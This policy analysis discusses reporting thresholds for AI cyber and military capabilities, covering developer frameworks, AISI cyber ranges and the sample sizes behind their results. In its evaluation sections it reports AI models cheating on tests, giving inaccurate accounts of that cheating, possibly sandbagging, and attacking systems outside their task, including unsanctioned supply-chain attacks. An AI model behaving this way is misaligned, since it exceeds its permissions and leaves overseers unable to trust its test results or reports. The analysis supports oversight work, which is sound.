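Uplift means how much more someone can do with the model than with other available means. The Forum found that most developers had settled on two main concerns: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can complete an entire attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats a model's discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step.

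Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the least specific of these thresholds. It sets a single cyber level, whereas for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks Google also tracks a lower one. A broad definition won't go out of date when attackers change their methods, but an outsider given Google's test results would struggle to tell whether a model had reached the level. OpenAI's definitions are easier to check, although people can still disagree about how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. The Forum acknowledges that developers don't agree on what counts as good security practice or how much uplift is "significant".

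OpenAI's High and Critical levels are also closer together than they look. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that High covers models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". Critical also involves zero-day exploits in such systems, but a Critical model can attack many of them, find flaws of every severity, and do so without a person's help.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, one of the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with the code, describes this as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model could do this by making attacks easier for newcomers or more damaging. OpenAI divides the risk into three tiers. The upper two largely repeat its High and Critical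 levels, though the middle tier also refers to uplift for "small organizations".

For a government's purposes, most of these definitions concentrate too much on people with limited skills. The Forum notes that they generally don't discuss the highly skilled, well-funded groups that may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, because it includes a model that helps a "well-resourced and expert actor" attack hardened targets in new ways. A developer mostly has to worry about its customers, few of whom work for a hostile intelligence service, but a government has to worry about such a service even if only a handful of its staff would use the model.

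Under its policy, Google aims to share information with governments when a model has reached one of its critical levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If a model reached the cyber level and Google added safeguards that it considered sufficient, the policy would not call for Google to share anything. Those safeguards would protect people only from Google's model, not from open-weight models that may soon match it, so a reporting trigger should depend on what a model can do without safeguards.

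### High and Critical in practice

OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). But according to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and could not rule it out.

OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It used one test for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Irregular, an outside security lab, found evidence against a High rating, as the model solved none of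 the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

The Critical level followed less than seven months later. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold. Besides the browser and operating-system attacks, OpenAI cited a test on recently disclosed browser flaws in which Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

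A reporting rule has to specify which of these two findings counts. If the developer reports only once it is sure, the government hears about Astra 25 days later and might never have received a report on GPT-5.3-Codex. If the developer reports whenever it can't rule out the capability, officials will hear about some models that turn out to be less dangerous. The earlier report seems better for a cyber trigger, because the developer can correct it later and a false alarm does far less harm than a late warning. The rule would still need to require a minimum set of tests, since a company that had tested very little could claim it had seen no sign of a problem.

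OpenAI also designed these levels for a different purpose, to decide which safeguards a model needs. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Officials would learn the most from a report on the first model to reach a level, but other models follow. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too, and rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical two months after Astra. If every model above a level required the same report, officials would soon receive one with every major release and learn little from it. A developer could instead report the first model to reach a level and, after that, only models that can do something substantially new.

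A government should be careful about writing a company's capability levels into its own rule. If a legal duty referred to "OpenAI's Critical level", OpenAI could change its own duty by editing the definition. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework that contains its levels.

### Why a list of forbidden abilities doesn't work

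Defenders need the same abilities that make a model worrying, such as finding zero-days or writing exploits. This is a problem for the simpler rule of listing those abilities and requiring a report on any model that has one. A company may hire penetration testers to break into its network before criminals do, and they go through much the same stages as a real intruder, including moving between machines and avoiding detection. They also write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious enough to fix quickly. OpenAI says it sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber, along with proposed patches.

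OpenAI met this problem when it decided which requests GPT-5.3-Codex should refuse. Its system card puts complex exploitation and AI-run searches for flaws in a "high risk dual use" category. A request becomes harmful when it enables unauthorised or destructive action on someone else's systems. Both kinds of request may require the same skill, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed. A capability test can't measure that agreement, because the developer runs the test before knowing who the users will be.

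A list would do less damage in a reporting rule than in a ban, since the developer could still sell the model after reporting it. But the list would cover almost any good security product, so officials would get many reports on models that mostly help defenders. It would also become outdated quickly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a capability that is advanced today may become normal defensive practice later.

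### Uplift, targets, human skill and patching

A more useful reporting trigger would depend on how much the capability changes what an attacker can do. The published definitions suggest four tests: how much the model adds to existing tools, which targets it works against, how much human skill an attacker still needs, and whether defenders can patch in time.

Uplift depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if, without frontier AI, people could not cause the harm with existing tools, and it gives 2021 as an example of a baseline date. Google compares its model with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available tools and research, which now include many AI models. Suppose each new model is 10% better than the best public one before it. Each release would look like a small change from that public model, but after ten releases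 the capability would be about 2.6 times its starting level. Against a fixed baseline such as 2021, nearly every new model would eventually show enough uplift to count. A rule could use the fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous, and compare the model with the last one reported to decide whether there is anything new to report.

The range of targets matters because a model that can attack one obscure program mainly endangers the people who use it, while one that can attack a popular browser or operating system endangers almost everyone. OpenAI similarly considered flaws in web applications, the only targets in one of its own tests, less useful to attackers than flaws in the core of an operating system. Systems that run a power grid can be important even if they are few, so a rule needs to cover both widely used software and critical systems.

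The human skill that an attack still requires determines how many people could carry it out. Developers can measure this by recording every point at which a person helped the model. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex took over a simulated server without help from someone who knew the right memory addresses, which earlier models had needed. This test could miss danger from experts, however, because even a model that is useless without a skilled operator might let an intelligence service run ten operations with the staff it now needs for one.

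Patching takes time because the software's maker has to write a fix and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. A browser may update itself within days, while the operator of an industrial plant may wait for the next planned shutdown. Meta's Cyber 2 is the only threshold in the table that explicitly refers to exploiting flaws before defenders can patch them. CSIS warns that attackers could outpace defenders' current procedures, at least until organisations have built AI into their defences.

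The developer can't easily apply this last test, because it probably doesn't know how long a rural water company would take to install a patch. Officials are more likely to know, or can find out, so it makes sense to base the duty to report on the other three tests and have officials use patching time to decide how urgently to act.

A capability should probably be reportable only if it provides uplift, because otherwise an attacker gains nothing from the model. A model that provides a lot of uplift would then be reportable if it worked against widely used or critical systems, or if it let someone with little skill run a whole attack. This rule is demanding for ordinary crime and easier to meet for the capabilities that states want.

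### Three hard cases

A model that finds many flaws but cannot exploit them would not meet the part of OpenAI's High level that concerns vulnerabilities, because that part requires automating both discovery and exploitation. An intelligence service with its own exploit writers could still use the list of flaws immediately. Defenders seem to gain more from such a model, since they can often fix a flaw without an exploit, but if it found thousands at once in widely used software, maintainers might take months to repair them all.

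Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this case. It found flaws in Firefox but almost never managed to turn them into exploits, while Mythos Preview later did. Officials reading a report on the earlier model would have learned which part of the attack was still difficult and that a better model might soon solve it. A model like this should be reportable if the flaws it finds are serious and affect important software, provided that people have checked a sample of them, since a long list of false alarms is of little use to an attacker. The developer should also report how hard it tried to get the model to produce exploits.

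A model that completes a simulated intrusion with no active defenders is harder to judge. GPT-5.3-Codex roughly fits this case. OpenAI cautioned that its simulated networks lacked the monitoring that might interrupt a real attack and had fewer of the distractions that build up with everyday use. Such a result is weak evidence of whether the model could break into a large bank's network, which a security team watches day and night.

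A test without active defenders is better evidence about organisations that have no security team. CSIS lists small businesses, municipal water systems and electric utilities among those that need help with their defences, and an attacker who broke into one at night might well meet no resistance. The flaws in such a test are often already known, and patches may exist that the organisation hasn't installed. Under the proposed rule, whether to report the result depends on whether existing automated tools could do the same. If they couldn't, and the model needed no human help, the developer should report it as a capability it cannot rule out. The developer should add that the test didn't show whether the model could breach well-defended targets, so that officials don't mistake the result for proof that their own networks are at risk.

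A model that only makes phishing cheaper meets three of the four tests but fails on uplift. Almost anyone with an email address is a possible target, the sender needs little skill, and no patch can stop a person from believing a lie. But criminals can already send huge numbers of deceptive messages, and the model mainly reduces the cost. OpenAI counts phishing as conventional abuse, and Microsoft's Medium level covers help with low-level phishing.

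Meta partly disagrees. Its Cyber 3 threshold covers widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, which don't have to involve any hacking. If a million victims lost $1,000 each, the total would match the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's legal framework, but that figure applies to a single incident, and these would be a million separate ones. Police and banks will also see the losses as they happen, whereas nobody outside the developer can see a new ability to write browser exploits. Cheaper phishing alone should therefore not trigger a report on national security grounds. A model that could keep up a believable correspondence for weeks with the few engineers who control a power grid, and then use their passwords to get in, would be different, because it would be carrying out much of an intrusion.

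## Measuring cyber capability and setting the threshold

A duty to report serious hacking ability requires a test, a threshold score and instructions for running the test. The benchmark behind Trump's order is classified, but AISI, a few outside laboratories and the developers have published enough results to show how well such tests work and where they fail.

### From exam questions to trials with people

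The cheapest tests are sets of questions about subjects such as encryption and malware. A computer can mark the answers, and every developer can use the same questions, so the scores are easy to compare. A model that does badly probably can't help an attacker much, but one that does well may know the theory without being able to apply it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that scores also rise when test material has leaked into a model's training data.

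Capture-the-flag tasks test practical skill. The model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks in four levels of difficulty, and describes the expert level as work that typically requires at least ten years' experience. AISI says no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that about a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

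These tasks leave out much of what makes an attack hard. The model is told that the system contains a flaw and what it has to fetch, whereas a real intruder may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also faulted the tasks for their limited complexity and for representing defensive monitoring poorly.

Testers can avoid planted flaws by using real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf products in which the model gets an objective but no known route to it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% and 30%. Sol did no worse on the medium challenges, so how hard a challenge is for people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

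A success against real software is strong evidence of capability, because the flaw exists outside the laboratory. OpenAI relied on such findings, in a browser and an operating system, when it rated Astra Critical. A failure is harder to interpret, since nobody knows whether the software contained a flaw that the model could have used. Testers who report the flaws also can't repeat the same test once the software's makers fix them.

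A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills in a long attack. Testers can see where the model gets stuck and how much human help it needs. But the result depends heavily on how many machines the designers include, how well they protect them and whether anyone is monitoring them.

In all these tests the model usually works alone, so none of them measures uplift directly. Help Net Security notes that AISI's latest range test did not measure help to a human attacker. To measure uplift, researchers have to run what the Forum calls a controlled trial, in which one group gets the model and another gets only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, preferably with people assigned to the groups at random. Such a trial would give the best evidence on whether a model lets a novice carry out a serious attack, which is one of the two main concerns in developers' published thresholds.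 But recruiting enough people takes time, and if developers reported only after a trial, government would lose much of the early notice that reporting is meant to provide.

### AISI's ranges and task lengths

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that open-weight models have also attempted. It runs from reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the attempt barely tested its skill with industrial ones.

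A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A report on a model can therefore go out of date before the developer releases a new model.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI uses measured times for over a third of its narrow tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the tasks and estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time.

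In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

Tests by other groups also suggest rapid progress. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from tests of software engineering by METR, a research non-profit. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive cyber skills with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's doubling time is close to AISI's, but their task lengths aren't comparable because Lyptus used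 a 50% success rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The newest results come from Zero Energy, the harder range in AISI's December 2026 report on the two Astra models. AISI spent five months building it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It simulates a fictional company with separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. The model had no login credentials and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's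 password on the research network.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

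A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended. The models could fake connections from inside the network and so reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens the evidence that they could have broken in from outside. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error doesn't explain the difference between the models.

The network was also small, used no cloud services and lacked one of the Windows features that protect stored passwords. But the NCSC thought it might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

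AISI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra need separate treatment because they measure whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of its task. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it carried out a complete supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people would install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

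These rates measure how often each model did something it had no permission to do. A model that never attacks uninvited might still be very good at attacking when a criminal asks. For a capability trigger, the 29.2% rate is best read as proof that Astra can complete such an attack in a simulation. It probably understates how often Astra would succeed on request.

### What ten attempts can settle

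Suppose a rule required a report on any model that finishes The Last Ones more than half the time. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April, but 10 attempts are too few to show that its true success rate is below that threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly one half would finish three or fewer of 10 attempts about one time in six. The table gives the range of true rates that fit each result, using the standard exact method at 95% confidence and assuming that the attempts are independent.

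| Model and range | Successes | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

Neither Mythos result is enough to tell whether the model passes. If the newer checkpoint kept succeeding 60% of the time, AISI would need about 110 attempts to be confident that the true rate was above half. The two results alone also don't show that the newer checkpoint was better, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. Only the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, though, which is further evidence that it was better.

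The rule therefore must specify what a developer does when the result is unclear. One option is to require a report only when the tester is confident that the success rate exceeds 50%. A developer could then avoid reporting by testing very little. If it ran only five attempts, it would never have to report, because even five successes are consistent with a true rate as low as 48%.

The opposite rule works better. It requires a report unless the tester is confident that the rate is below half, so both Mythos checkpoints would be reportable. It also gives developers a reason to test more. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, its true rate would probably be between about 21 and 40%, and its developer would not have to report it.

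Requiring success in half of attempts may also be the wrong pass mark. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a network with a security team, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so success at the first attempt matters more. It therefore makes sense to require only one success on a range without defenders, and more on a range with them.

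If one success is enough, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If the model succeeds one time in a hundred, the tester needs 299.

At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 29 attempts would cost about $5,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Running them one after another would take almost 19 days, but a tester with several copies of the range could run them at the same time. However many attempts a tester runs, they all use the same network, so twelve successes are strong evidence about Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about a bank's network.

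### How a test gives the wrong answer

The most common way to underestimate a model is probably weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out its full ability. One example is testing it with too small a computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) increased the estimated length of the tasks that the best models could complete from about two hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

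AISI found that agents use millions of tokens on tasks that take an expert an hour and billions on tasks that take a week, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A score that is still rising when the test stops is a sign of this problem. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in April, so its result of 3 out of 10 partly depended on when AISI stopped the test.

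A model's score also depends on the tools and instructions it is given. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard way of equipping a model for these tests, which makes their results hard to compare. A fault in the test can also stop a capable model, which is partly why AISI increasingly reads its test transcripts. A developer that reports a low score should be able to show how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities and what stopped the model.

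Safeguards can also hide a capability. A model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same score as one that can't, and a criminal may later find a way round the refusal. The Forum says developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find its maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how well the safeguards work. A capability trigger should use the result from before safeguards were added. Refusals in the transcripts are a clear sign that the safeguards were on during the test.

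OpenAI says AISI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, to measure the model's underlying capability. AISI also gave the model internet access so it could download tools as a human attacker would. Testing this way can be dangerous, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation.

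A model may also behave differently when it notices signs of a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In a capability test, a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for failures on tasks easier than ones it has already solved. Neither sign is proof, and a model that never mentions the test may still have noticed it.

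Models can also score too well by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs on AISI's cyber tests. For example, they looked for solutions online or attacked systems outside the task. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, so testers have to check the transcripts. A success won by cheating shouldn't count towards the pass mark. But if the model got the flag by breaking into the machine that hosted the test, the developer has found a hacking skill that officials would want to know about.

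A saturated benchmark, one on which the best models get nearly everything right, can't measure how good they are. Mythos Preview solved all six of the AISI tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

Saturated benchmarks make it hard to settle disputes about which model is more dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Matching scores could mean the models are equally capable or the benchmarks are too easy to separate them. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has passed a low threshold.

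AISI's ranges have no live defenders, and neither did OpenAI's, which makes attacks look easier. In The Last Ones, a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and a team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Testers who can't add live defenders could at least record which actions would have raised an alert, and when. Officials could then judge whether an ordinary company would have noticed the attack in time.

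### Fixed, relative and tiered thresholds

A rule with a fixed threshold might require a report on any model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours. If the government publishes the threshold, developers know in advance which models will count. A model that reaches the threshold through a series of small improvements must still be reported.

A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, however. If the best model can complete two-hour tasks today, that time must grow sixfold to reach a 12-hour threshold. This would take about a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, or almost 21 months at AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months. After that, nearly every new frontier model will cross the threshold, leading open-weight models will follow some months later, and officials will learn little from each further report.

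The threshold also needs to specify a computing budget, because the best models in AISI's study would fall well short of 12 hours on the small budget but exceed it on the large one. The budget also affects how quickly the threshold becomes outdated. AISI found that growth over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the doubling time were 4.7 months with the small budget, it would be about three months with the large one, and the threshold would last less than eight months.

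A relative threshold compares a new model with a reference model, such as the best one already reported. Suppose developers had to report any model that could complete tasks twice as long as the reference could. If the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months and the whole industry shared one reference, officials would get two or three reports a year. If five companies each followed that trend and used their own last reported model as the reference, officials would get about 13.

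Such comparisons are fairer when both models are given the same test and the same budget. The Zero Energy results are much more informative because AISI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, which could not solve the range under the test conditions. But a relative threshold stops working when the test is saturated, because its tasks are too short to show whether the length of task a model can complete has doubled. A small set of tasks can also mislead, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, according to AISI. If the reference is another company's secret model, a developer needs the government's help to run the comparison.

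Tiered thresholds attach different duties to different levels. One workable version would have three tiers:

- A model that solves most expert capture-the-flag tasks has to take the range tests.
- A model that finishes an undefended range even once goes into a report to government.
- A model that breaks into a hardened range, or finds and exploits new flaws in widely used software, requires a report within days.

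Mythos Preview would have reached at least the second tier in AISI's April test. GPT-6 Astra would have reached the third based on OpenAI's browser and operating-system results, months before AISI tested it on Zero Energy. Tiers give officials some warning that a more serious report may follow, but a model can skip one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every attempt it finished, so a tier for models that occasionally solve the range would have given no warning of Astra.

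The Forum also describes thresholds based directly on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. In principle these come closest to what a government cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably enough to decide who has to report.

A tiered rule with fixed entry points seems best for a reporting duty, with a relative test for later models that reach the same tier. The regulator would need to review the fixed points about every six months, because if task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 between reviews.

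### Compute as a first screen

Testing every AI model in this way would waste effort on thousands that could not break into any system. The Forum suggests screening models by training compute first, then comparing those above a threshold with a reference model. Since developers know their training compute in advance, the screen takes little effort and gives both sides time to prepare.

Training compute should determine only who has to test their models. It can't show who has something to report, because a model's measured ability also depends on how much computing power it gets after training. In AISI's study, a larger token budget alone increased the measured task length about sevenfold.

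The screen can also be fairly low, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary round of tests, while a model the screen misses may never be tested. A low screen would still miss a small model trained specifically for security work, so the duty to test should also cover any model that a developer trains or sells for finding flaws or attacking networks. Developers should repeat the tests when they have a substantially better checkpoint, since only the newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower.

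## Choosing the military capabilities that count

Cyber tests have many faults, but officials can at least read the scores and argue about where to set a threshold. Developers publish much less about whether a model would help an army find targets, plan a campaign or design a missile. Most of the public evidence comes from press coverage of the 2026 war with Iran and from Anthropic's account of how people misused its models.

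Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons need a separate class of trigger. Treaties restrict them, several developers already test their models for related capabilities, and a small group that obtained one could kill thousands of people. This section covers more ordinary military uses of AI, as well as whether AI could find hidden nuclear weapons.

### Intelligence and targeting

An intelligence analyst compares satellite images, intercepted messages and older reports to work out what is at a location and whether it matters. A general-purpose model can process far more of this material than a person can, summarise it and suggest which sites to look at first.

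The US military used Anthropic's model Claude in this way when it attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command platform. The system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

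The evidence that US forces used Claude is fairly good, although the Post's sources were unnamed and both Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. The evidence of uplift is much weaker. Maven already had more than 20,000 military users in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Nobody has published how many targets those users would have found without Claude. Claude may also have been replaceable. A senior Pentagon official claimed that US forces used xAI's Grok in the strikes too, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

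Fast analysis can also be wrong. In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report written with AI had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship that spring. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered where the claim came from.

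This story needs caution because CNN relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command had issued a statement. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Other outlets' reports don't confirm the story because they are based on CNN's. If the story is accurate, an analyst trusted a bad answer, rather than an automatic warning system raising a false alarm. It would be evidence about how the military uses chatbots, and a capability trigger would not have caught the mistake.

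A developer can test some of the skills involved, for example by asking a model to identify vehicles in public satellite images or reconcile contradictory documents. It can't easily reproduce Maven, whose results also depend on Palantir's software and secret data. Developers can sometimes notice hostile users on their ordinary services. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target US naval forces. A developer will probably see much less of what its own government does with a model on a classified network.

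### Planning and command

Once an armed force has chosen a target, its staff must decide which weapon to use, who will fire it and what to do if the plan fails. A general-purpose model can draft such plans, check them against the available supplies and revise them when something changes. The Decoder reported that in Iran, Palantir's system recommended weapons based on stockpiles and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. One of the Post's sources said commanders could now do in near real time what had taken weeks of preparation.

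Nobody has publicly separated Claude's contribution from that of the rest of the platform. A developer that tested only the bare model could therefore badly underestimate its military value, just as poor tools lead to low scores on cyber tests.

Faster planning also may not bring victory. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A trigger based on how many targets or plans a model produces in an hour would be a poor guide to how much the model strengthens an army.

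A developer could measure planning skill more usefully by having retired officers compare a model's plans with those of a trained staff in the same exercise. This would cost far more than an ordinary benchmark, and most developers have little reason to pay for it unless they want to sell to a defence ministry.

### Drones and weapons engineering

Small drones usually can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs, so they steer and recognise objects with smaller, specialised software. Frontier models contribute mostly by helping people write that software. They can also help write the programs that divide work among a group of drones.

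The best evidence comes from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. It documents six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). The users in Russia included freelancers working on a swarm of autonomous drones designed to crash into their targets.

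In Yemen, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers to develop guidance and control code. The group had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glider. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. The plans are weak evidence of what Claude can do, since anyone can plan a hypersonic missile. It matters more that a group short of engineers got far enough to launch a rocket.

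AI can also help a weapons programme by aiding theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian-speaking spies who used AI throughout their operations. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which gave them the design, the parts list and details of an unannounced product. A country can also pass a capability to its allies. The security company Recorded Future (2026) says the technology in Russia's AI-equipped drones could reach Iran.

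Developers already test coding and engineering, so they will usually know when a model gets better at both, but they can't tell from the scores who will benefit. Software that keeps a crop-spraying drone clear of trees also helps an armed drone reach its target. Anthropic found all six of its weapons cases by monitoring how people used Claude. None involved the company's Mythos-class models, so a reporting trigger that applied only to each developer's most capable model could have missed them.

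States with established arms industries already have engineers, so a model mainly saves them time. The US government has wanted its own manufacturers to benefit from this, which was part of the Commerce Department's case for collecting reports in 2024.

### Offensive cyber operations

Armed forces and intelligence services break into computers to spy on an enemy or to disable its communications and weapons. These attacks go through much the same stages as any other intrusion. In one case reported by Anthropic, Russian-speaking spies scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. When security software detected their malware, their AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

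A capability like this doesn't need a military trigger, because a good cyber trigger already covers it. The developer can use the same tests whether the eventual target is a bank or a defence ministry. Military equipment that runs unusual software is a partial exception, since a developer is unlikely to have any to test on.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines or mobile lorries so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. The ability to retaliate after such an attack is called a second-strike capability. It deters a first strike only while the weapons stay hidden.

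Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might pinpoint mobile nuclear launchers and make the ocean "transparent", which would expose submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also lists easier detection of warheads, missiles and submarines among the ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A general-purpose model could help find such weapons by searching huge numbers of commercial satellite images and combining them with shipping records, news and social media posts. There is no well-documented public case of a frontier model doing this successfully.

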